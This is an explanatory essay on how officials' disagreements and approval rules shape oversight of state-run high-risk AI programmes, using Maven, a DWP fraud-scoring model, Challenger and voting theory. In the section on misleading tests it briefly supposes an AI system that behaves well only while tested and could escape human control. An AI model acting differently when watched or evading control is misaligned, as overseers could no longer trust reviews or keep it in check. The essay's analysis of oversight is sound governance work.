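# Disagreement among officials and internal checks in government-run high-risk AI programmes

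## What is a state-run high-risk AI programme, and who inside government can check it?

A state-run AI programme is one that a government funds and directs, even if a contractor builds the system. Such programmes already help armies find targets and welfare offices look for fraud. A programme is high-risk if the failure or misuse of its system could cause deaths, violate people's rights on a mass scale or leave humans unable to control the system. The officials in charge sometimes disagree about whether to fund a system, how closely to examine it or when to use it, and some of them can slow or stop the work. Whether their disagreements make a programme safer depends a good deal on their powers.

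### Three examples

The Maven Smart System, built for the Pentagon by the software company Palantir, is the US military's main AI platform for command and targeting. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, Maven began in 2017 and picks out objects in imagery and video so that analysts can look at anything unusual in near real time. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) reported a senior official's count of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the US campaign against Iran had begun. Another official credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that campaign, or roughly 340 a day. The figure doesn't show how many of the targets the software suggested or how many were mistakes. The pace still matters for safety,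 because checking each target carefully takes time and more targets require more people to check them.

In Britain, people who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to pay their bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to score these requests for the risk of fraud. The department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025, according to its own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). Requests with high scores go to an employee, who approves or declines them without seeing the score or any sign that a model selected the case. The department found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff declined flagged requests from both groups at about the same rate. The model also flagged some age groups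 more often but less accurately. The department judged the concern minimal, partly because the median delay for flagged requests that staff then approved was one day. It kept the model running and promised to retrain it. By the department's account, this is a borderline case of high-risk AI, because a day's wait is a small harm compared with an air strike, but the model affects many people who have asked for money to live on.

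There is no publicly known national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a possible "US National Project" in which the government races to build such systems and to gain control over AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher rate the project's risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and humans losing control of the AI as high. They rate its risk of misuse by outsiders as low, because a central project can limit who gets the technology. Both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and favour an international halt instead, so these ratings are the judgement of advocates. People often compare such a project to the Manhattan Project, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks this comparison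 is misdirecting AI policy.

The US government defines high-risk AI differently. Under a 2025 memo from the White House budget office, an AI system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or similarly significant effects (Langevin 2026, *Who Governs Government AI?*). The memo excludes ordinary commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors (Wiley, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*). The test depends on how the output is used in a decision, not on how many people are at risk. So a tool that wrongly refuses one person a benefit can qualify, while a very capable model still in the laboratory might not, because nobody yet bases decisions on its output.

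### Funding, oversight and deployment

Officials in these programmes fight over three decisions, and each one changes the risk in its own way.

Funding determines whether a system exists, how large it grows and how fast. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Maven's contract to more than $1 billion, and in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a "programme of record", a formal programme with an established place in the budget. Funding is an imprecise way to control risk, because a cut may end a dangerous project or only stop its testing while the project continues.

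Disputes about oversight concern who examines the system, when, and with how much access. Oversight helps by making it more likely that somebody notices a fault while there is still time to fix it. Small changes in the wording of the rules can matter. The Biden administration's rules assigned the independent review of a risky system to the agency's Chief AI Officer or an advisory board, and required continuous monitoring afterwards. According to Langevin's comparison, the 2025 memo allows anyone in the agency who did not help to develop the system to review it, and lets agencies decide how often to check it again.

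Deployment covers where officials use the system, on whom, and with how much human control, as well as whether they keep it running once faults appear. These decisions determine how many people a hidden fault can affect. Most of the harm from Maven and the British model would arise at this stage. In an AGI project, however, if the danger is that people lose control of the AI, the accident could happen during training or testing, before anyone has asked for permission to deploy, so objections held until then would come too late.

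### Who can do what

An official who disagrees may only be able to give advice, which others can ignore. Some officials can delay a programme by asking for another test or holding back money. Some can refuse to sign a document that the programme needs. Others can reveal a problem to people who would not otherwise have heard of it. The strongest power is a veto, which lets one person or office stop a decision alone.

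| Actor | Job | Usual powers |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Sets priorities, appoints ministers | Veto; can also overrule most objections from below |
| Minister (in the US, a secretary) | Runs the department | Veto within the department; can approve against advice |
| Programme manager | Runs the system day to day | Delay; can pass bad news upwards or sit on it |
| Lawyers | Judge whether a use is lawful | Advise; refuse to sign a legal clearance |
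| Testers | Measure whether the system works | Advise; delay until results are in |
| Budget office | Divides the money, often sets conditions | Delay; withhold funds |
| Inspector general | Investigates the agency, with some legal independence | Expose; recommend changes |

These powers are typical, but they vary by country and programme. Refusing to sign is the hardest to judge from outside. The 2025 memo requires someone to sign to accept the risk of a high-impact system. An official who refuses has a veto only if nobody else may sign instead. Otherwise, leaders can take the form to a more willing colleague, and the refusal only delays approval.

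The same memo lets each agency's Chief AI Officer grant a waiver, which formally allows a programme to skip a required check. One permitted ground is that the check would create an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's work, which Langevin considers a looser standard than the previous one. Some of these officers have expert staff, while others hold the post on top of an unrelated job. Agencies must report their waivers to the budget office, which wrote the memo. The office also chairs the council of Chief AI Officers, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes. Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies* says that agencies must include budget staff on their own AI boards. Formal powers are not always used, however. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the actions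 that the main federal AI rules then required.

A head of government can also rearrange all of these oversight roles. In October 2026 President Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported that the body has no statutory authority, so any influence it has inside government comes from the president's backing.

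The programme manager is at the other end, with little formal authority over policy, but usually learns of a fault first. It helps if other officials know who the manager is. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November 2026 Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directed Maven. The office in charge had just taken a new name and removed all but two of its leaders from its website. By contrast, DWP's public record of its advances model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, gives the post of the senior official responsible but withholds the model's architecture, its training data and how often staff use it. That official also heads the team that owns the model, and so is well informed but not very independent.

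### Internal and external checks

Everyone in the table works inside the executive branch, and they act as internal checks when they delay, change, expose or stop a programme. Legislatures, courts, outside auditors and the press are external checks. Insiders have better access and can act before a system goes into use, but their careers depend on the government they are checking. Outsiders have more freedom but usually get involved later, with less information.

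Outside bodies also differ in how much power they have. GAO can recommend changes but can't order them. In its October 2026 audit, it suggested that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to carry out earlier advice. Congress has more power, and in 2022 an official blamed it for holding up a planned transition of Project Maven (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

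In the British case, internal and outside checks depended on each other. DWP's own analysts had found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in a fraud-detection model for Universal Credit advances. The public learned of this because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information rules, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee drew on the charity's evidence when it criticised the department, which then promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to the charity's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. None of this stopped DWP from using the model. A watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain later looked into possible nationality discrimination and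 closed the matter with no further action, according to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

### Why officials disagree

Officials sometimes disagree because they have different information. For example, a tester may have watched the system fail in fog while the minister has seen only a summary. Officials may also weigh the same facts differently. Two of them may accept the same estimate of civilian deaths but disagree about whether a military gain justifies those deaths. Sometimes they are competing over which office gets the money, staff or credit.

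Disputes over facts, values and rivalry between offices also need different remedies. Sharing the test results may end a dispute about facts. Somebody with authority has to decide a dispute about values, because no test result will end it. Rivalry needs a ruling on whose job it is, but it is hard to identify because rivals rarely admit to it and usually have respectable arguments. A fair way to tell is to ask what evidence would change an official's mind. If the official would accept the programme only if their own office ran it, whatever the evidence, the dispute is about rivalry rather than safety.

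The political scientist Graham Allison built a theory of government around disagreements among officials in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis. In his model of bureaucratic politics, a government's actions result from bargaining among officials rather than from the choice of a single mind. These officials hold different jobs, see different sides of a problem and have unequal power, and the outcome may be one that none of them intended. An official's post largely predicts the position he or she takes.

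Disagreement between agencies delayed the spy flight that found the Soviet missiles in Cuba. On 4 October 1962 American officials decided to send a U-2 aircraft over western Cuba, where some analysts already suspected a missile site, but the successful flight took place ten days later. The State Department feared the consequences of losing a plane and pressed for something less risky, such as drones. The Defense Department wanted an Air Force pilot in uniform. The CIA argued that the flight was intelligence work and therefore its job, and that its own U-2s were better at avoiding Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. They settled on Air Force pilots flying CIA planes, once the pilots had trained on them. Allison used the delay mainly to illustrate a companion model about organisational routine, but it is also an example of bargaining. The State Department was weighing one danger against another.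 The Defense Department and the CIA both had sensible arguments but were arguing largely over whose job it was, while the government went without the photographs it needed.

Scholars have strongly criticised the theory. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined the internal logic of Allison's three models and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation". *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein's review of the 1999 edition, argued that the new edition neither explains the crisis nor fixes some of the first edition's conceptual problems. Another objection to any model of government as bargaining is that a president appoints most of the other bargainers and can dismiss many of them. For AI programmes, the model is a poor guide to who will win a dispute, but is probably most useful as a reminder to ask which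 office an objection comes from.

### False approval and false rejection

An official who must approve or reject a system can make a false approval, which lets an unsafe system go ahead, or a false rejection, which stops a safe and useful one.

Suppose the official thinks the system is unsafe with probability q. Call the harm of a false approval A and the loss from a false rejection R. Approving carries an expected cost of q × A, and rejecting carries one of (1 − q) × R. Approval is the better choice only when the first is smaller, which works out as

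q < R / (A + R).

If a false approval would be nine times as bad as a false rejection, the official should approve only when the chance that the system is unsafe is below one in ten. If it would be ninety-nine times as bad, the limit is one in a hundred. For a system that might escape human control, a false approval could be so harmful that almost any doubt is enough to refuse, unless a false rejection would also be enormously harmful. People who fear that a rival country will build such a system first think it would be.

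This inequality covers all three sources of disagreement. Officials with different information disagree about q, and those with different values disagree about how A compares with R. Rival officials replace the losses to the public with losses to their own office, such as blame or a smaller budget.

With the same evidence, a stricter check produces fewer false approvals but more false rejections. The same trade-off applies to individual claims in the British model. DWP could pay every request without checking, which would let fraud through, or make every claimant prove everything first, which would delay payments to honest people. Only better evidence can reduce both errors at once. The department reports that its model finds risky requests about three times as well as random selection, so staff can catch more fraud with the same number of checks.

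Agencies can try to get that kind of evidence about a whole system by starting small. The 2025 US memo exempts pilot projects from the full list of safeguards if they are limited in size and length and the Chief AI Officer approves and tracks them. This is sensible for a benefits tool, whose early mistakes officials can find and correct. It is much less sensible for a system whose first serious failure could leave no chance to correct it, because somebody should be able to refuse even the pilot.

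## Is unanimous approval a sign that a programme is safe?

An official who needs to estimate the chance that a system is unsafe will usually ask several people to review it. Unanimous approval sometimes means that this chance is tiny, but reviewers may also agree because they all relied on the same bad data or because nobody felt free to object. If either is at all likely, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of safety than a vote that includes an objection.

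### The Condorcet jury theorem

The optimistic view of group review goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question that has a right answer. Each has the same probability p of being right, and p is more than one half. The probability that the majority is right is then

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), summed over every h greater than n/2.

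Here h is the number of voters who get the answer right, and C(n, h) is the number of ways of picking h people out of n. The formula adds up the chances of every result in which the majority is right. According to the theorem, this total rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time with three reviewers, 94 per cent with five and 98 per cent with nine.

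Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the votes are independent, meaning that knowing one reviewer was wrong gives you no reason to expect the same mistake from the next.

Condorcet's formula starts from the truth and predicts the votes, whereas an official sees the votes and has to infer the truth. For that, the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the votes would be if the system were safe than if it were unsafe. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, shows that when h reviewers approve and k object, the ratio is

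(p / (1 − p))^(h − k).

Each approval multiplies the ratio by p / (1 − p) and each objection divides it by the same factor, so only the margin between the two sides matters. A 507 to 493 vote, with a margin of 14, is therefore stronger evidence than a 12 to 0 vote, with a margin of 12. This looks absurd mainly because a real 507 to 493 split would make people doubt that the voters were much more accurate than coin flips.

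### Five reviewers and a little pressure

If five reviewers each judge correctly 80 per cent of the time, each approves a safe system with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2, so a single approval favours "safe" by 4 to 1. If their judgements are independent, five approvals favour "safe" by 4^5, or 1,024 to 1. With four approvals and one objection, the objection cancels one approval, and the ratio falls to 4^3, or 64 to 1.

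Now add a 5 per cent chance that pressure, say from a deadline or an impatient minister, makes all five approve whatever they think. The other 95 per cent of the time they judge freely, as before. The chance of five approvals is

- 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8^5 = 0.361 if the system is safe
- 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^5 = 0.0503 if it is unsafe

Dividing one by the other gives about 7 to 1.

Pressure makes unanimous approval weaker evidence of safety because it raises the chance that reviewers all approve an unsafe system. Five reviewers who were free to disagree would all wrongly approve an unsafe system about once in 3,000 attempts, but pressure produces the same result one time in 20. Almost all unanimous approvals of unsafe systems therefore result from pressure.

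Pressure of this kind can't produce a four-to-one vote, because it would have made the fifth reviewer approve too. The reviewers must therefore have been free of it. The 0.95 appears in both cases and cancels, so the ratio is still 64 to 1. A four-to-one vote supports the system about nine times as strongly as a unanimous one.

How far unanimity loses its force depends on the 5 per cent.

| Chance of pressure | Five approvals favour "safe" by | Four approvals and one objection favour it by |
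|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 249 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 1% | 32 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 5% | 7 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 10% | 4 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 20% | 2.3 to 1 | 64 to 1 |

Unanimous approval is stronger evidence of safety than the split vote only when the chance of pressure is below about one in 200. At 10 per cent, five approvals are about as strong evidence as one approval from a reviewer who is not under pressure. Hiring better reviewers helps only up to a point, because if the chance of pressure is c, unanimous approval can be at most 1/c times as likely for a safe programme as for an unsafe one. At 5 per cent, that limit is 20, even with five infallible reviewers.

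Adding reviewers can make unanimous approval weaker evidence of safety. If each reviewer errs a fifth of the time when free to judge, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the whole panel is pressured to approve, unanimous approval is most convincing from a panel of three, where it favours "safe" by about 9 to 1. From a panel of ten, it favours "safe" by only 3 to 1. Ten reviewers free of pressure would all approve a perfectly safe system only about 11 per cent of the time, because at least one would usually object by mistake, so unanimous approval from ten is a reason to suspect pressure.

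This can change a decision. Suppose an official initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and will approve it only if q is below 10 per cent. The split vote lowers q to about 1.5 per cent, so the official should approve. The unanimous vote, with its 5 per cent chance of pressure, leaves q at about 12 per cent, so the official should refuse.

Objections are not good news in general, because modest changes to the assumptions can weaken or reverse the result. If pressure sways each reviewer only 90 per cent of the time, a lone objection no longer proves that the other four were free of pressure. The split vote then favours "safe" by 18 to 1 and the unanimous one by 11 to 1. If the pressure is all-or-nothing, as in the original case, but reviewers pass 95 per cent of safe systems and 40 per cent of unsafe ones, they rarely object without cause. A vote of four to one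 then favours "safe" by less than 3 to 1, while unanimity favours it by about 13 to 1. In all these versions, a small chance of pressure makes unanimous approval much weaker evidence of safety.

### When agreement is too good to be true

The mathematics follows *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016), which applied it to police identity parades. Based on eyewitness experiments, Gunn and colleagues assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. They then added a 1 per cent chance that the parade was biased, for instance because the suspect looked conspicuous, in which case witnesses would choose the suspect 90 per cent of the time regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaked at three unanimous witnesses and then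 fell, without ever reaching 95 per cent. Even when only one parade in 10,000 was biased, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues cite an ancient precedent from the Sanhedrin, the high court of classical Jewish law. It tried most capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted the defendant if all of them voted to condemn. The Talmud's explanation is that the court had to delay sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues argue that the rule also made statistical sense, though they concede that their curves are unlikely to be exactly right, partly because the judges talked to one another. All these results are calculations, and the 5 per cent is an assumption too, because nobody seems to have measured how often pressure determines the outcome of a government review.

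Reviewers can also make the same mistake without being pressured. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes still aren't independent if they have read the same evidence or learned the same methods (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as such a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. If there is a one in ten chance that a contractor's test report would mislead any careful reader, then 500 officials who rely on it will together be right at most 90 per cent of the time.

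For high-risk AI, misleading tests may be a worse problem than pressure on reviewers. Reviewers can resist pressure, but a system that behaved well only during tests would mislead all of them, however brave they were, and repeating the tests would not help. Gunn and colleagues make a similar point about a program that checks whether numbers are prime. Running the check again reduces its ordinary errors, but repetition cannot bring the error rate below the chance that a memory fault makes the program accept every number.

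Unanimity remains strong evidence when a shared failure is much less likely than the reviewers' ordinary mistakes. This is most plausible when the reviewers gathered their own data by different methods and wrote down their judgements before hearing anyone else's. It also helps if the question is easy, because agreement is then expected. The direction of any pressure matters too. Pressure to approve can't explain five objections, so they still favour "unsafe" by the full 1,024 to 1. Even in a compromised review, agreement can become strong evidence again if the reviewers still respond a little to the truth. Gunn and colleagues show that confidence would then fall as signs of bias accumulated and later rise again, but only after far more results than a government panel is likely to supply.

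### The Challenger launch

NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to failed seals in a joint of the right booster rocket. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

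The seals relied on rubber O-rings, and people on both sides knew that hot gas had damaged them on earlier flights. In July 1985 Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches because of the damage, but he then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials at the top of the launch chain did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings and make them seal too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later compared this to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a teleconference that evening Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. As far as Boisjoly knew, everyone at Thiokol agreed.

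The engineers' evidence was thin. The worst leak of soot had happened on the coldest flight, but soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, called the recommendation appalling but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes.

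With the line muted, Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until it was clear that nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, the other engineers stayed silent. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said that they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Mason and Lund, then made the decision. The Commission describes this as a "final management review", though people often call it a vote. The engineers had no part in it, and Boisjoly testified that nobody had polled him.

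Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts. Lund also testified that the burden of proof had switched that night. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but now its managers were looking for proof that the booster would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund said.

At about 11 p.m. another of the four managers, Joe Kilminster, came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle manager, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly had concluded that there was no point in speaking up. During the break and again after the call, Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who was in Florida for the launch, urged Mulloy and Reinartz to delay it but could not persuade them.

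At about five the next morning, Reinartz and Mulloy told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that the two organisations had resolved the matter. Lucas later recalled hearing of "a unanimous position between Thiokol and the Marshall Space Flight Center". The launch director and the two most senior shuttle officials heard nothing about the argument.

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their decision at Marshall's urging, to please a major customer. Mulloy denied telling them to reconsider, and Mason said that Marshall's criticism had made little difference to him. Lucas and the launch director testified that they would have objected or held the launch had they known more. It is hard to know how much weight to give that testimony, since by then they risked nothing by saying so.

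Thiokol differed from the five-reviewer example in that pressure didn't make everyone approve. The engineers objected strongly, but management recommended launching, and by the time the matter reached Lucas it was no longer presented as an issue. Somebody in Lucas's position would find it hard to tell this apart from a case where pressure had made everyone approve. An official at the top could still have learned something from the sequence of recommendations, had anyone reported it. Pressure from Marshall, Thiokol's customer, could easily explain the final recommendation to launch, but it can't explain the earlier recommendation against launching, which Marshall did not want to hear.

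### Groupthink or normalisation of deviance?

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed a popular explanation for disasters of this sort in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He argued that members of a close-knit group come to value agreement so highly that they stop examining their plans properly. They keep doubts to themselves, pressure anyone who objects and treat silence as consent. Some act as "mindguards", keeping unwelcome information from the leader. Janis's best-known example was the Kennedy administration's decision to back the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

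Some of this fits Challenger well. Boisjoly kept quiet when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and Reinartz took the silence for agreement. Reinartz had also decided earlier that evening not to alert his superiors. But the people on that call were hardly a close-knit group. Some worked for a contractor and others for its customer, they were in three states, and they had argued openly for about two hours.

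The theory has held up poorly. Janis started mostly from known fiascos, with the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis as contrasting successes, and anyone who looks for suppressed doubts before a fiasco will probably find some. In a 1993 review, Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller found little evidence that the causes and symptoms Janis listed occur together as a package. Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared historical cases in 1992 and found that poor procedures went with the symptoms but closeness within the group did not, even though the theory is about close-knit groups. Roderick Kramer argued in 1998, using records released since Janis wrote, that political calculation explains the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions better. A more modest claim survives, that leaders who make their wishes plain and discourage objections hear less of what they need to know.

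In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the years before the launch and described a "normalisation of deviance". Engineers and managers found unexpected damage to the O-rings, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. The shuttle came home safely, so similar damage looked less alarming the next time. On Vaughan's account, most of these people were following the rules, and each step was officially approved under those rules.

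Much in the record supports this. The Commission found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the fault in the joint, then failed to fix it and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk". Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, testified that the booster project didn't class O-ring erosion as an anomaly. The project therefore produced no anomaly reports, which were one way he might have learned of the erosion.

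The two explanations lead to different remedies. A leader trying to prevent groupthink would invite outsiders and protect objectors. Those steps would do less against normalisation, because an outsider who asked about the O-rings would have heard, truthfully, that NASA had studied the problem and accepted it. The Commission put more weight on bad communication, and its interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center. Vaughan's account suggests that passing concerns upwards might not have been enough.

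Vaughan seems to explain better why years of O-ring damage had caused so little alarm. Normalisation less obviously explains the last half-hour, when engineers who had lived with the same damage wanted to stop the launch and their managers overruled them. Vaughan's answer is that engineers in NASA's culture were expected to back their objections with numbers, and Boisjoly had none. That is probably part of the explanation, but so are the managers' rank and their wish to keep NASA as a customer, and neither depends on the group being close-knit.

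Both accounts can be applied to AI programmes, with some care. Contractors and customers have much the same incentives in software as in rocketry, and an agency can get used to an error rate as easily as NASA got used to soot in its boosters. But NASA could recover its boosters and inspect the damage. An office that runs an AI system may have nothing comparable to inspect unless somebody decides in advance to record the system's mistakes.

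### What to ask about a unanimous decision

An outsider can't judge what unanimous approval means without knowing who was asked. The Commission found that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the Challenger teleconference, and that none sat on the team that managed the countdown. A list of signatures can also exaggerate how many independent opinions there were. If five reviewers work for the office that owns an AI system, or all took their figures from its contractor, their approvals may be little better evidence of safety than a single approval.

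The order in which people spoke matters almost as much. Reviewers who write down their views before the minister or the head of the programme speaks are at least giving their own opinions. If the recommendation changed, somebody should be able to name the evidence that changed it. During Thiokol's break, Mason was reassured by older tests in which a ring had still sealed with a large piece cut out of it, but nobody had new measurements of how the joint behaved in the cold. Early drafts are worth asking for because objections are most likely to be missing from the final version.

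Officials may also keep quiet because objecting can bring hostility from colleagues. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule temporarily lost full control as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. When NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, presented the agency's investigation in February 2026, he said the most troubling failures were in decision-making and leadership, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Witnesses described yelling in meetings, colleagues berating safety engineers while their microphones were muted, and a climate in which leaders ignored dissent, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. NASA eventually judged the capsule unsafe for the astronauts' return and brought it back empty, so caution can prevail even in those conditions. But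 people who attended those meetings had good reason to hesitate before objecting at later ones.

An outsider can use a panel's past decisions to judge how risky it is for members to object. If the panel has approved every system it reviewed, including several that later failed, the chance of pressure or some other shared error is probably well above 5 per cent, and another unanimous approval is very little evidence of safety. If it has sometimes refused, and the people who refused still have their jobs, its approval deserves much more trust.

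## How many officials should have to agree before a system is built or used?

A government can't always tell whether its reviewers felt free to object, but it can choose how many of them must approve a system. Requiring more approvals lets through fewer unsafe systems but also blocks more safe ones. If the reviewers judge separately and honestly, simple arithmetic gives the size of each effect.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

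In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project passes up a chain and goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. A minister's department is usually a hierarchy. A scientist who can apply to several funding bodies faces a polyarchy, because any one of them may pay for the work.

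Suppose that each of three reviewers approves a safe system with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Chance of approving a safe system | Chance of approving an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All three must approve | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.3³ = 0.027 |
| Any two must approve | 0.972 | 0.216 |
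| Any one must approve | 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 | 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 |

The hierarchy approves about a tenth as many unsafe systems as a single reviewer does, but it rejects 27 per cent of safe systems instead of 10 per cent. The polyarchy almost never rejects a safe system, but it approves about two thirds of the unsafe ones.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out which rule is best. Write q again for the chance that a system is unsafe, A for the harm of a false approval and R for the loss from a false rejection. The choice depends on the ratio

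β = (q × A) / ((1 − q) × R).

The panel should demand more approvals when β is high because unsafe systems are common or very harmful. With the three reviewers above, it should ask for one approval if β is below about 0.06, two if β is between 0.06 and 1.3, and all three if β is between 1.3 and 27. If β is above 27, even three approvals are not enough, and the panel should refuse everything.

If a system is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and a false approval would be nine times as bad as a false rejection, β is 9 and all three reviewers should have to agree. If a false approval would be ninety-nine times as bad, even a unanimous vote by these three could not justify going ahead. Sah and Stiglitz set this case aside by assuming that some workable rule exists, but it may be the case that matters for the most dangerous AI systems. Approval by five such reviewers would be enough, though requiring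 all five to agree would reject 41 per cent of safe systems. Better tests would help more here than adding reviewers, because three reviewers who each passed only one unsafe system in ten would also be enough if all approved, and would reject only 27 per cent of safe systems.

A hierarchy also needs fewer reviews than a committee in which everyone reviews everything. In the example, an unsafe system gets 1.4 reviews on average before somebody stops it, while a committee would always carry out three. But every reviewer above the first knows that a colleague has already approved the system, which makes it harder to judge it afresh.

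These results assume that the reviewers are equally able, want the same thing and report only a yes or a no. In safety work, the last assumption leaves out a lot of useful information, because the reason for an objection often matters more than the objection itself. The results also assume fixed error rates, although Sah and Stiglitz note that people may apply a stricter or looser standard depending on their organisation. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note, found that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually inefficient, so an intermediate rule is worth considering before an agency chooses either.

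### NASA's chain of approvals

The political scientist Martin Landau argued that overlapping offices, which reformers tend to condemn as waste, make government more reliable because one office can catch what another misses. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended his work into a broader theory of reliability and applied it to NASA. In this theory, an agency can fail by acting when it should wait or by waiting when it should act, and a duplicate office helps with only one of these. For example, if two valves sit one behind the other on a water pipe, either can stop the flow even if the other is stuck open. Putting them on parallel branches instead protects against a valve stuck shut, because water can still flow through the other branch.

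NASA required officials at each level to approve a launch in turn, so any one refusal could stop it. That suits an agency that fears a bad launch more than a late one. On the night before the Challenger launch, a refusal by the contractor Thiokol was at first enough to block approval. But Thiokol's managers then withdrew the refusal, and the officials higher up never heard about it.

Another signature above William Lucas's would probably have changed nothing, because whoever gave it would have received the same summary he did. A chain of approvals protects against a mistake only if later reviewers can see the evidence that earlier reviewers disagreed about.

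### The unilateralist's curse

A polyarchy can arise without anyone planning it. Several agencies may each have the money and staff to build the same system, or several laboratories may each hold the same dangerous result. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that in these cases the project goes ahead more often than it should, even if everyone involved cares only about the common good. Each of them judges the project with some error, and the most optimistic one acts. If ten agencies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking an unsafe system for a safe one, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent.

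Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar winner's curse. The winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Careful bidders allow for this, and officials can do the same. In the three-reviewer example, if an official approves a system and learns that both colleagues refused it, the three judgements together favour "unsafe" by about 16 to 1.

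Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in these situations. People might instead talk first, hold a vote or defer to the majority view. For a government, this means a strict rule inside one agency does little good if another agency, or a contractor with its own funds, can go ahead anyway.

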